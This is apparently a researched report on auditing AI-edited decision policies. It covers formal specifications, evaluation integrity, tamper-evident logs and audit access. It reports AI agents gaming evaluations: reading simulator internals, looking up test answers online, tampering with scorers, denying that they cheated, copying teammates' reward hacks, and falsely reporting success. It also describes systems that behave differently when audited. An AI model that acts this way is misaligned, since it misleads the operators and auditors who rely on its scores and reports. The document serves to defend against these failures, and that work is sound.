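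With this rule, an auditor could have found the fault without any unfamiliar jobs. Z3's proofs covered targets from 5 to 15 mm, which excluded the 2 mm job, but the fault also exists inside that range. With a target of 5 mm and a slab of 7.05 mm, the same controller requests a reduction of 0.7 mm, which the simulator would ignore. The rule still wouldn't guarantee that every job finishes. A controller that removed 1 mm per pass would satisfy it but need 90 passes to roll a slab from 100 mm to 10 mm, and a job allows only 25.

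A partial remedy was to keep four controllers with different strengths, simulate each new job with all of them, and use the best result. When four controllers from the same search run were chosen by their performance on the familiar jobs, this method failed on only one of the 42 unfamiliar jobs.

The specifications also left out the strain on the mill, since they covered only the controller's choices and not the resulting forces. Over the 81 familiar jobs, the best controller exceeded the limits on force or torque (turning force) 13 times, while the baseline did so 4 times. Exceeding a limit lowered the score but wasn't forbidden. An operator who read "all safety properties proved" could easily have assumed that this included the mill's force limits.

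To prove a limit on force, the auditor would also have to put the physics of rolling into the solver. *Controller Synthesis with Inductive Proofs for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2015) gives two reasons this is hard. The formulas must describe every step of the process, and complicated physics may require approximations so cautious that the solver can't prove a true property. One way around this is to find a certificate, a formula that extends a proof about a single step to many steps. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes both the controller and the certificate, and separate software checks them.

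### False proofs from a faulty tool

Running the audit on all 174 controllers also exposed faults in the audit tool, which Siboni and colleagues fixed before producing their final results. Errors in the tool's test masks had wrongly flagged 22 controllers. Some masks were one entry too short, which affected 11 controllers. Some allowed a waiting time and speed of zero, which the real mask blocks, and this affected the other 11.

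The tool also produced false proofs, which, unlike false alarms, give no one a reason to look again. When the translator from Python to Z3 reached a line it couldn't handle, it kept the variable's old value. For the best controller, Z3 therefore used a reduction of zero at every thickness. A constant never falls as the slab gets thicker, so Z3 "proved" the rule that a thicker slab gets at least as large a reduction. In all, the tool produced false proofs of this rule for 63 controllers and false refutations for another 45.

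In fact, with a target of 5 mm, the best controller removes 2.0 mm from a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm from a 7.05 mm slab. The 207 test inputs did not reveal this either. With the translator corrected, Z3 proves the rule for none of the 174 controllers, so only the tests check it.

Another false proof covered every controller. The formula for the waiting-time rule compared a fixed expression with itself, so it was true of any program. With the right formula, Z3 proved the rule for 98 controllers. In both cases, Z3 correctly solved the formula it was given, but the formula was wrong. An auditor who receives a list of proofs should therefore ask how the operator tested the translation into formulas.

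### Proofs about an edit

An auditor with few or no specifications can still prove exactly what an edit changed, without relying on a sample of states. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced Margrave, a tool that finds every difference between two versions of a set of access rules, which determine who may do what with a record or file.

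In one example, a university adds teaching assistants to its rules on grades, and a careless edit gives them the same rights as the faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the new rules permit and the old ones didn't, and four of them involve final grades. Adding teaching assistants shouldn't affect final grades, so an administrator could spot the mistake even if nobody had written a rule about it. After a correct edit, the list contains only requests by teaching assistants that involve internal grades.

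Even on the computers of the time, Margrave took two milliseconds to compare two versions of the rules for a real conference-management system. The method suits access rules because they are simple and separate from the rest of the software. Fisler and colleagues warn that comparing two general programs is much harder and may not produce anything useful to the person who maintains the rules.

Cedar, an access-rule language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), now has similar tools. Its designers restricted the language so that a solver can always settle such questions correctly, according to *Cedar* (2024). AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a free toolkit from June 2025 that compares two versions of a rule set. For each type of request, it reports whether the new version is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable (each version allows something the other denies).

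In AWS's example, a photo-sharing service splits one long rule into three shorter ones that look equivalent. The toolkit reports that the new version is less permissive, because its ban on access to private photos now also applies to the photos' owners. AWS has also proved that its translation from Cedar to the solver's formulas is correct, which protects against the kind of error that produced the false proofs in the steel study.

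The same approach could work for a pricing program that is simple enough to translate. Suppose an editing agent reports that it changed a hotel's prices only for states with fewer than ten rooms left. The auditor gives the solver both versions and has it search for a state with ten or more rooms left in which the prices differ. If there is none, the report is correct. Siboni and colleagues used a related technique for their rules about waiting time and speed, comparing two copies of one controller on different inputs. Proving that the agent's report is correct doesn't show how often the policy reaches each state, which the edit may also have changed.

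### Who writes the specification?

Formal proofs have long required scarce specialists. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make them common, because a language model can write the proof and a checker will reject any wrong proof. Defining the specification would then be the hard part, and he thinks AI might help with that too. *The Specification Spectrum*, from Imperial College London, is more sceptical, noting that full formal verification still doesn't suit every large software system.

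The steel study shows how easily a specification can be incomplete. Its researchers knew enough about rolling to list 11 properties but left out progress. People can also write a rule incorrectly. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) describes some rules for blocking access that forbid access the organisation grants, and others that never forbid anything.

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still be wrong, because the specification may leave out a requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list, where the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items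 as the input. No proof tool can detect this omission, because the proof does not involve the original request to sort a list.

If an AI writes both the policy and the specification, it can put the same mistake in both. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested how often this happens. They gave three language models a written requirement and a program that might be wrong, and asked each to write a specification for checking the program. Only about a quarter of the specifications written for 903 faulty programs were usable and faithful to the requirement.

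Most of the bad specifications did no direct harm, because the faulty program still failed the check, though for the wrong reason. But the faulty program passed in 185 of 2,709 attempts (7%). In 111 of those, the model had copied the program's error into the specification, and in the other 74 the specification was too weak to catch the error.

That 7% is high, given that correct programs passed only 18% of the time. If half the programs were faulty, about 27% of those that passed would be faulty. The programs came from coding contests, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the rates for decision policies could be quite different. But the result is a good reason not to let the editing agent derive the specification from its own code.

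The alternative is to settle the specification before writing the policy. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a language model breaks written access requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer approves or rejects each one. Software combines the approved conditions into a target, which consists of requests the policy must allow and limits it must not exceed. The model then writes the policy and can't change the target.

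In 200 test cases with a known correct answer, 197 runs produced a policy that provably met its target. Of these policies, 178 allowed exactly the right requests. The other 19 met targets that were themselves wrong, and 17 of those targets required the policy to allow something it should have denied. The same model working without this process got 132 of the 200 cases right. The reviewer can be a person or another language model, but Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

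Somebody still has to check the specification, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether it is right. A few methods make this easier. Amster and colleagues, for example, have one model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. On specifications in the programming language Dafny, this method averaged 93% accuracy on matching and mismatched pairs, versus 84% when one model saw both the requirement and the specification. Stronger models benefited less in a variant of the method. The plain-English version should also help managers who can't read formulas.

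*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) instead runs random tests on the specification itself, to find out whether it accepts wrong results or rejects right ones. An auditor can start with an even simpler test, checking whether the specification accepts an obviously useless policy. A steel controller that never thins the slab would satisfy all three safety properties, and anyone who had tried one would probably have noticed that the list needed a rule requiring progress.

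## Can the agent that made the edit distort the results of its own evaluation?

Few edited policies come with a proof, so most audits rely on scores. The agent can inflate those scores without intending to cheat, either by using information that the policy won't have after deployment or by writing scoring code that contains an error. Luck also inflates the winning score when software picks the best of many candidates.

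### Information the deployed policy won't have

*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) compared several systems that improve programs by repeatedly proposing changes and scoring them. One task, like one of Vulcan's, was to decide when a job with a deadline should run on cheap spot machines. The score was the negative of the cost in dollars, so higher was better. During development, one system's agent found that it could read the simulator's internal record of when spot machines would be available later in the run. It scored −85.4 using this record, which a real scheduler would not have.

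The score alone might not have looked suspicious. The starting policy scored −96.5 and the best legitimate one −87.6, so reading the future gained only another 2.2 points. Two other systems never found this flaw in more than 20 preliminary runs, so a few clean runs don't show that a simulator is secure. Held-out episodes wouldn't have exposed the cheating either, because the policy could have read the future in those too. Borthwick and colleagues fixed the problem by redesigning the interface so that programs could no longer reach the simulator's internals.

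NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test with information that the test's designers didn't intend it to have and that a realistic setting wouldn't provide. The information can also come from outside the simulator. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent from Meta that beat the best published result on 11 of 20 machine-learning tasks. They then read all the solution code and found that five of the 11 successes relied on doubtful methods. On a set of financial questions, for example, the agent downloaded the public dataset, built a lookup table of the correct answers and got a perfect score of 1.0. The previous best was 0.78.

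### A perfect score from a labelling error

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also describe an agent that got a perfect score by mistake. The task was to predict which of two chatbots a person would prefer, or whether the result would be a tie. The measure was log loss,

L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer in case i. A perfect model scores 0, and one that gives the correct answer a 30% chance every time scores about 1.2.

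The agent wrote its own scoring code, which stored the correct answers as words but set the scoring function to look for numbers. The function found no matches and returned 0, a perfect score, without an error message, whatever the model had predicted. A search that used this score would keep the program as its best candidate indefinitely, because no later program could score better. The agent's comment in the code shows that it expected numbers, so this looks like an ordinary programming mistake. Running the same code on deliberately useless predictions would have exposed it.

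### How much of the best score is luck?

Suppose an agent produces 2,500 hotel price tables that would all earn the same in the long run, and software scores each one on 500 simulated episodes. The scores will still differ, because the simulated demand happens to suit some tables better. The confidence interval that Zhu and Chang report for 5,000 episodes implies a standard error of about $0.44 per available room. For 500 episodes, the standard error would be 0.44 × √10, or about $1.40.

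If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 2,500 scores will on average be 3.5 standard errors above the true value, or 3.5 × $1.40 = $4.90. In the hotel study, the benchmark earned $6.00 more than the starting table. Luck could therefore make a useless edit appear to close about four-fifths of that gap.

| Equally good candidates | Average lead of the best, in standard errors | Lead with 500 episodes each | Lead with 5,000 episodes each |
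|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | $2.20 | $0.70 |
| 100 | 2.51 | $3.50 | $1.10 |
| 500 | 3.04 | $4.30 | $1.30 |
| 2,500 | 3.50 | $4.90 | $1.50 |

Assuming that the candidates' scores are independent is pessimistic when every candidate faces the same episodes, because weak demand lowers all the scores together. Zhu and Chang's paired comparison implies a correlation of about 0.9 between the revenue from the language-model editor's table and the revenue from the benchmark. If all 2,500 candidates were this closely correlated, the winner's average lead would fall to about $1.60. Neither this estimate nor the one that assumes independence measures the bias in the hotel study, where software chose the winner by its price mix, not its revenue.

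Luck also makes a loop choose the wrong candidate. Borthwick and colleagues calculated that when three programs with true success rates of 70%, 69% and 68% compete on 20 tasks, the best one comes first only 45% of the time, not much more often than in a random draw.

### Why the final test works only once

The winning table's score during selection is its true value plus an error. The table came first partly because its error was high, so on average that error is $4.90 instead of zero. A test on new episodes has a new error, which averages zero because it had no influence on the choice. If every table is really worth $103, the winner will score about $107.90 during selection, but usually between $102.10 and $103.90 on 5,000 new episodes.

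The bias returns if the team uses the final test to choose among tables. Suppose the first winner disappoints, so the team asks the agent for another table, tests it on the same 5,000 episodes, and continues until it has tried 20. If the tables are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring of the 20 will score about $0.80 too high. That is more than the $0.57 difference between the language-model editor and the diagnostic projection in the hotel study. The bias can grow if the agent sees each result, because it can then adapt its edits to those episodes.

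A simulator can easily generate new episodes for every final test. Real records are harder to replace, so an operator that relies on them should save the final test for a policy it is ready to deploy. A fresh test removes only the effect of luck on the score. If the simulator leaks information or the scoring code is wrong, the final score will still be wrong.

### Agents' reports and cheating rates

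An agent's report of success is poor evidence that such problems are absent. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave a coding agent 20 tasks in the business software of an invented company, such as filling orders within a budget. They ran it with two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared the resulting database with the correct one. The agent did well on easy tasks and badly on the hardest, but it "almost always reported success" in both cases. The paper gives no exact rate, and newer models may report more accurately.

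In one case, the rules allowed orders only from American vendors. The database recorded each vendor's country, but the agent's code looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the vendor's name. The code ran without errors, so the agent got no sign that it had broken the rule. Ivanov and colleagues think this explains much of the overconfidence, because software reports a badly formed command at once but rarely reports a bad business decision.

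Some agents also deny what they have done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute's own account, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. It is hard to establish whether the models meant to deceive anyone, but an auditor can disregard what they say about their own behaviour without settling that.

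Cheating rates now vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It lists the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%, while the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. For example, one agent that was asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

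Even at the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% of runs, a search with 125 independent runs, as in the hotel study, has a 63% chance of including at least one cheat (1 − 0.992¹²⁵). Since the loop keeps the highest scorer, a cheat that raises the score has a good chance of being selected. The true risk for a particular policy could be much higher or lower, depending on what the agent can access.

A cheat can also spread if the loop shows the agent earlier candidates. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and told them that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". An operator that finds a cheating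 candidate should therefore delete it from the pool, not just give it a low score.

### Keeping the evaluation out of the agent's reach

The simplest safeguard is a fixed list of permitted edits, like the one the validator enforced in the hotel study. Such a list stops the agent from changing the simulator or the measures, but it doesn't control what the agent can read. The simulator should therefore give the policy only the information it will have after deployment. An agent with internet access may still find the test answers online, as Meta's agent did.

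The scoring code should run somewhere the agent can't change it. Meta's system divides the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final one. The agent submits a program, other software scores it in a separate container (an isolated computing environment), and the agent sees only the score. A further test set is kept out of both the search and the final choice.

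Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared a system with outside scoring to one in which agents chose their own test data and reported their own scores. After 72 hours, the system with outside scoring ranked on average at the 76th percentile of human competitors, while the other ranked at the 56th and had not improved since hour 24. The systems differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from taking the scoring code away from the agent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute most of the gain to using the same data for every candidate, which stops a program from winning because it had an easy test.

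### Letting the model diagnose but not decide

An operator can go further and bar the language model from editing the policy, as in the loneliness simulation from *Separating Diagnosis from Control*. The simulated care home has 30 residents, and its policy consists of three settings: the intensity of social events, how lonely a resident must be to qualify for home visits, and the probability of a visit. Every seven days, a language model assesses the loneliest residents and rates how urgently they need each kind of help. Fixed formulas then adjust the settings based on these ratings. For example, if the average urgency rating for visits exceeds 0.75, the probability of a visit rises by 0.05, up to a limit of 0.5.

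The table shows average loneliness after 200 days, on a scale from 0 to 1, over four test runs with different starting networks.

| Who or what sets the policy | Average loneliness |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.717 |
| Settings that never change | 0.674 |
| Model diagnoses, a simple switch sets the intensity of social events | 0.680 |
| Model diagnoses, fixed formulas adjust the settings | 0.607 |
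| Model chooses the settings within the same limits | 0.687 |

The study attributes the formulas' advantage partly to their small, steady steps, whereas the model's choices went up and down. But the formulas never changed the social events, and in all four runs they moved both visit settings to the most generous values allowed, while the unchanging policy used less generous settings throughout. Nobody tested a policy that offered the maximum number of visits from the first day, which might have done as well without any diagnosis. The study also used a small, older language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

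This design limits the damage a bad diagnosis can do by keeping each setting within a known range, however wrong the model is. That is the more useful feature for an auditor, who can simulate the extreme combinations of settings before deployment and decide whether even those would be acceptable.

### What the limits cost

Tight limits can exclude better policies. If an agent may change only the prices in a hotel's existing table, it can't add a column for trade fairs, even if fairs explain most of the hotel's busy nights. In Borthwick and colleagues' scheduling task, the system whose agent had read future data also produced the best legitimate policy. It worked in one long session with few restrictions on exploration, which may have helped it find both the data and the policy. But freedom to explore isn't always an advantage. On the other three tasks, the same system scored lower than RoboPhD,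 which starts a new session for each program.

Separate selection data also has a drawback, because tests used to choose between candidates can't help the agent improve them. Borthwick and colleagues halved the selection set from 200 examples to 100 for two systems on four tasks, and the final test score improved in all eight comparisons. They attribute this to the extra candidates each system could then try. Meta's system also did almost as well when it chose its final program on the data that had guided the search. An operator with little data could reasonably give up a separate selection set, but would still need an untouched final test to measure how well the chosen policy performs.

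It makes sense to be stricter about the evaluation than about the edits. Access to the scoring code or future data adds no real value to a policy, so blocking it shouldn't exclude any policy that would work after deployment. A list of permitted edits, however, can exclude good policies, so the operator may want to extend it over time. The agent could describe a change that isn't on the list, such as the column for trade fairs, and let a person decide whether to allow it.

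## What records must an outside auditor be given, and who should have written them?

An outside auditor doesn't see the agent edit the policy, so the auditor has to rely on records, which the operator's own software usually wrote. The records an audit needs depend on what the operator claims about the policy, so the operator has to state that claim first.

### A claim that records can settle

Nobody can check the claim "our agent is safe", because nobody can say which records would settle it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that a claim must specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the rule and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and how the auditor will decide.

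The verdict is "supported" if the records include every action covered and each one obeyed the rule. It is "contradicted" if they show that at least one action broke the rule. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

In one invented example, a firm says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The checkable version is that, for each email with attachments the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person approved every recipient and attachment beforehand. The approval must have taken place on a server the agent doesn't control. The agent, the approval server and the mail gateway each keep a log.

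For one email, all three logs match. For another, the agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the approval server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, that email alone contradicts the claim. A storage fault destroyed the approval records for a third email, so the claim can't be checked for that one. The gateway's log also lists four emails in a period for which the agent's log lists three, even though the agent's log has a valid signature.

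One exception is enough to contradict a claim, but supporting it requires evidence that no exception is missing from the records. Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor can never reach a verdict of "supported" from the audited party's records alone, because any such records could also exist if the agent had broken the rule once and left no trace. They have not yet tested the method on a real system.

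### "The edited price policy stays within approved limits"

This claim could mean at least three things. Suppose a hotel allows an edited price to differ by at most $40 from the last approved price for the same state, and requires the new table to earn at least the benchmark amount minus $1 per available room.

| Claim | Records, and who writes them | Verdict before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Every price in version 8 is within $40 of the version 7 price | Both tables, from storage the agent can't change; the limit, which managers signed before the edit | Supported or contradicted, after a program compares all 9,000 entries |
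| In simulation, version 8 earns at most $1 less than the benchmark | Simulator code and both policies from the operator; results from the auditor's own run | Any of the three |
| Every price charged in March is within the limit | The booking system's log and the payment company's records | Undecidable, because no guest has paid yet |

The table that the language model edited for Zhu and Chang would have met the $1 limit in their simulator, because the confidence interval for its revenue extended to $0.69 below the benchmark's revenue. With a $0.50 limit, the result would have been inconclusive.

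The auditor can't settle the claim about March before deployment, but can check whether the hotel will keep the records needed to settle it later. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field can make it impossible to tell whether a rule was followed, however many events the log contains. If the booking log includes the price but not the number of rooms left, nobody can tell which entry of the table should have applied.

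### Why a signed log can still be incomplete

Operators often offer signed or "tamper-proof" logs as evidence. These protect the entries from alteration, but they don't ensure that the log contains every relevant event.

Most such logs use hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

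hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is entry i and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 5 of 10, the stored hashes no longer match from that point on. But if a crash wipes out entries 9 and 10, the first eight still match perfectly. If the software never wrote an entry for a failed test, there is nothing to match.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness, the software that runs an agent and usually also writes its log. The researchers made the harness leave the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. All 28 logs passed the harness's hash-chain check. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

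Records can be incomplete even when no one intends to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected tool calls and logged neither the calls nor the rejections.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people whether anyone had changed them. The model that best distinguished altered logs from originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. By majority vote, the human readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

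A second record worked much better. Software outside the harness logged the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that were started, and the files that were changed. A mechanical comparison of the two records then found 64 of 66 alterations in a new set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The researchers had fixed the comparison rules before those runs. All the tasks involved coding and took at most seven minutes, so longer editing runs could be harder to check.

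An operator that controls both records could still falsify both. A copy held by someone else guards against this. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the outside log exactly.

When an agent proposes candidate policies and an evaluator scores them, the evaluator can provide a second record of the candidates if it runs where the agent can't tamper with it. If the agent's log lists 2,400 candidates and the evaluator scored 2,500, the auditor knows to ask about the other 100.

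### Refusing actions that the system can't record

A stricter design writes the record first and refuses the action if the record can't be saved. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that works this way. It decides whether to allow each action an agent requests, and it saves every decision to a hash chain in a database before it answers.

Shaw ran the service 70 times and caused a fault in 65 of those runs by crashing, freezing, slowing or cutting off part of the system, or by filling its storage. The log contained all 125,112 decisions that the service returned. Shaw then let the database confirm entries before they were safely on disk. Crashes in five runs erased the log entries for seven decisions that the service had already returned, but the hash chain still passed its check every time.

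Even the strict version records only decisions, not whether the actions were completed. In 287 cases the log contained a decision that never reached the requester, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the standard client software's two-second timeout. An auditor who needs to know whether an action took place must also have a record of its effects.

The guarantee slows the service down. At 20 decisions per second, saving the record took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds the server spent on each decision. One customer could make about 58 decisions per second before more than 1% of answers took over half a second, although this varied from 19 to 64 between repetitions. The service also refuses most requests while its database is down. Shaw built both the service and the program that checked it, and ran everything on one laptop, so the speeds may not carry over to other machines. Nian and colleagues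 measured a similar median delay of 8.3 milliseconds in a different system that checks and records each action before it runs.

Recording decisions would barely slow an editing agent. At 13 milliseconds each, recording 2,500 candidates would take about half a minute, and refusing an edit while the log is down only delays it. A live pricing system can't just refuse to act, because guests can't book a room without a price, but the hotel could use a fixed, approved price until the log works again. The auditor should check whether the system is set to block actions that have no recorded decision, since the default in Shaw's system lets them go ahead and leaves only a marker.

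### The file an auditor needs

When there is no log of an expert's actions, the auditor needs other evidence about the policy and how the agent arrived at it. Each item below supports a particular conclusion.

| Item | Who should write or hold it | Conclusion that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new versions, with a list of differences | A version store the agent can't change | The agent changed only what it reported |
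| Edit history, including rejected candidates | The evaluator, outside the agent's reach | The winning score isn't mostly luck |
| Test code and data | The operator's test team; the auditor reruns the tests | The score measures what the operator says it does |
| Simulator validation | Staff who compare its predictions with real results | Results in the simulator will carry over to real use |
| Standard of comparison, dated before the edit | The managers responsible for the policy | The policy is acceptable, not just different |
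| Known gaps | The operator, with additions from the auditor | The finding covers the situations that matter |
| Fingerprint of the audited version | The auditor, who compares it with the deployed version | The operator deployed what the auditor checked |

The auditor needs to know how many candidates were rejected, though operators may be tempted to leave them out because they never went into use. The number matters because luck inflates the best of 2,500 scores much more than the best of ten. *ProbeAudit* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that choose scientific experiments: a record of the winning choice alone can't show whether the system had good evidence or was lucky. The paper recommends that the system declare its candidates, measure of success and budget before it sees any results.

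In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found some evidence that the full history helps. They asked a language model to detect faulty methods in the work of AI systems that run experiments and write up the results. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Price policies may be easier or harder to check than research papers, but an editing agent also tries many things and presents the best one.

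The standard of comparison can be a benchmark policy, a panel's decisions or another substitute for an expert log, as long as the file identifies it. The list of gaps should contain specific entries, such as "no real bookings exist for prices above $200 in a weak market", because a general warning that simulators are imperfect would not help the auditor decide what to test.

The fingerprint is usually a hash. For a price table, the hash should cover both the table and the code that turns live information into a state. If the hotel changes its definition of a "strong market" after the audit, the table's hash stays the same, but guests may pay different prices. For a trained model, the hash should cover the weights, the code that prepares the inputs and any rules that adjust the outputs.

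### How much access is enough?

In early 2024, outside auditors could usually only submit inputs to leading AI models and see the outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued for two more kinds of access. Internal access lets the auditor examine a model's weights and calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers the organisation's documents, code, data, methods and internal test results.

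*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor needs at least query-only access, which gives direct evidence about the system, works with any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also argues that the results are faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the system doesn't treat the auditor differently from other users. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, cite Volkswagen's emissions software, which behaved differently under test conditions, and warn that an AI system could do the same.

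The value of internal access also depends on the type of policy. An auditor who can query all 9,000 states of a hotel's table can reconstruct the whole table, so internal access adds nothing. A trained model has far too many possible inputs to query them all. In both cases, the auditor can't learn from queries about rejected candidates or how the operator validated its simulator. Organisation-wide access is therefore more important than internal access for most edited policies.

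*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) combines access, time and trust into four AI Assurance Levels. The levels are meant for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
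| 2. Moderate | Months; partial internal access, test logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years; full internal access and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs everywhere and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

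In January, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might be feasible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

An audit of one hotel's price table should cost far less than any of these, because the auditor can read every entry and rerun the simulator. The levels are still a useful model for reporting how much the auditor took on trust. At level 1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At level 2, the auditor mainly uses direct evidence, repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the audited system is the deployed one. An auditor who checks a price table and accepts the operator's log without a second record should state this next to the finding.

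### Secrets, personal data and security

Operators have good reasons not to hand over the whole file. It may contain trade secrets, personal data, and information that helps criminals. For example, someone who obtained a bank's fraud rules could learn to avoid them.

Ordinary safeguards deal with much of the risk of giving auditors access. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work in secure rooms on the operator's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality agreements like those of financial auditors. They add that employees, whom rivals regularly try to recruit, may be a greater risk than auditors. Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock version of the system and data, then have the operator run them on the real system and data. For personal data, Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs,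 with limits on access and storage.

The auditor needs protection too, because an operator that sees the tests can tune the policy to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that also stop the operator from watching or influencing the tests.

Attested hardware can protect both sides of an audit. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the computer's operating system can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how the processor signs a report containing a hash of the software and settings loaded at the start, and a fresh number from the auditor so the operator can't reuse an old report. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the developer and auditor load the model, test code and data into such an environment, which runs the tests and produces a signed result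 for a public register.

The signed report shows which software ran, but not whether its tests were any good. If the hotel's price table loads after startup, the hash covers it only if the software hashes the table too. The auditor also has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of secure hardware by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in live use.

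A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. It can convince an auditor that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private information behind it. For example, a hotel could prove that all 9,000 prices in a secret table are within the approved limits.

Such proofs are very slow for large models. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one system needed 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (short pieces of text) of a language model's output, while the model took 0.095 seconds to produce them. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered a product for this, and rated the method as still needing research and development. Speed should be less of a problem for a price table, which involves far less calculation than a language model. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider full proofs best suited to occasional audits, where the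 operator doesn't have to prove every decision.

A valid proof can still mislead if the operator knew the test data in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, built a model that scored over 99% on the audit data but below 30% on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, but they had designed the training data so that the model would pass that test. Six of the nine published audit methods they reviewed were at least partly open to this kind of attack.

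Their remedy is to lock the policy before anyone chooses the test data. The operator first sends the auditor a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal the policy but prevents the operator from swapping it later. The auditor then draws new test data. For the hotel, the operator would commit to the table before the auditor picks the random seeds for the 5,000 test episodes. If the table isn't secret, an ordinary hash is enough.

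## Who has to check an edited policy, by law and by common practice?

A fingerprint can show that a policy has changed since its audit, but whether anyone has to check the new version depends on the law. A hotel that lets an AI agent rewrite its price table every night must obey competition and consumer law, though in most places no law requires anyone to test the table before it is used. Lenders, device makers, trading firms and public bodies often face stricter rules. Even under those rules, the organisation that changed the policy usually decides whether the change is big enough to need a check, and often does the check itself.

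### When an edit counts as a new system in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Setting hotel prices isn't on the list, and the entry on credit excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

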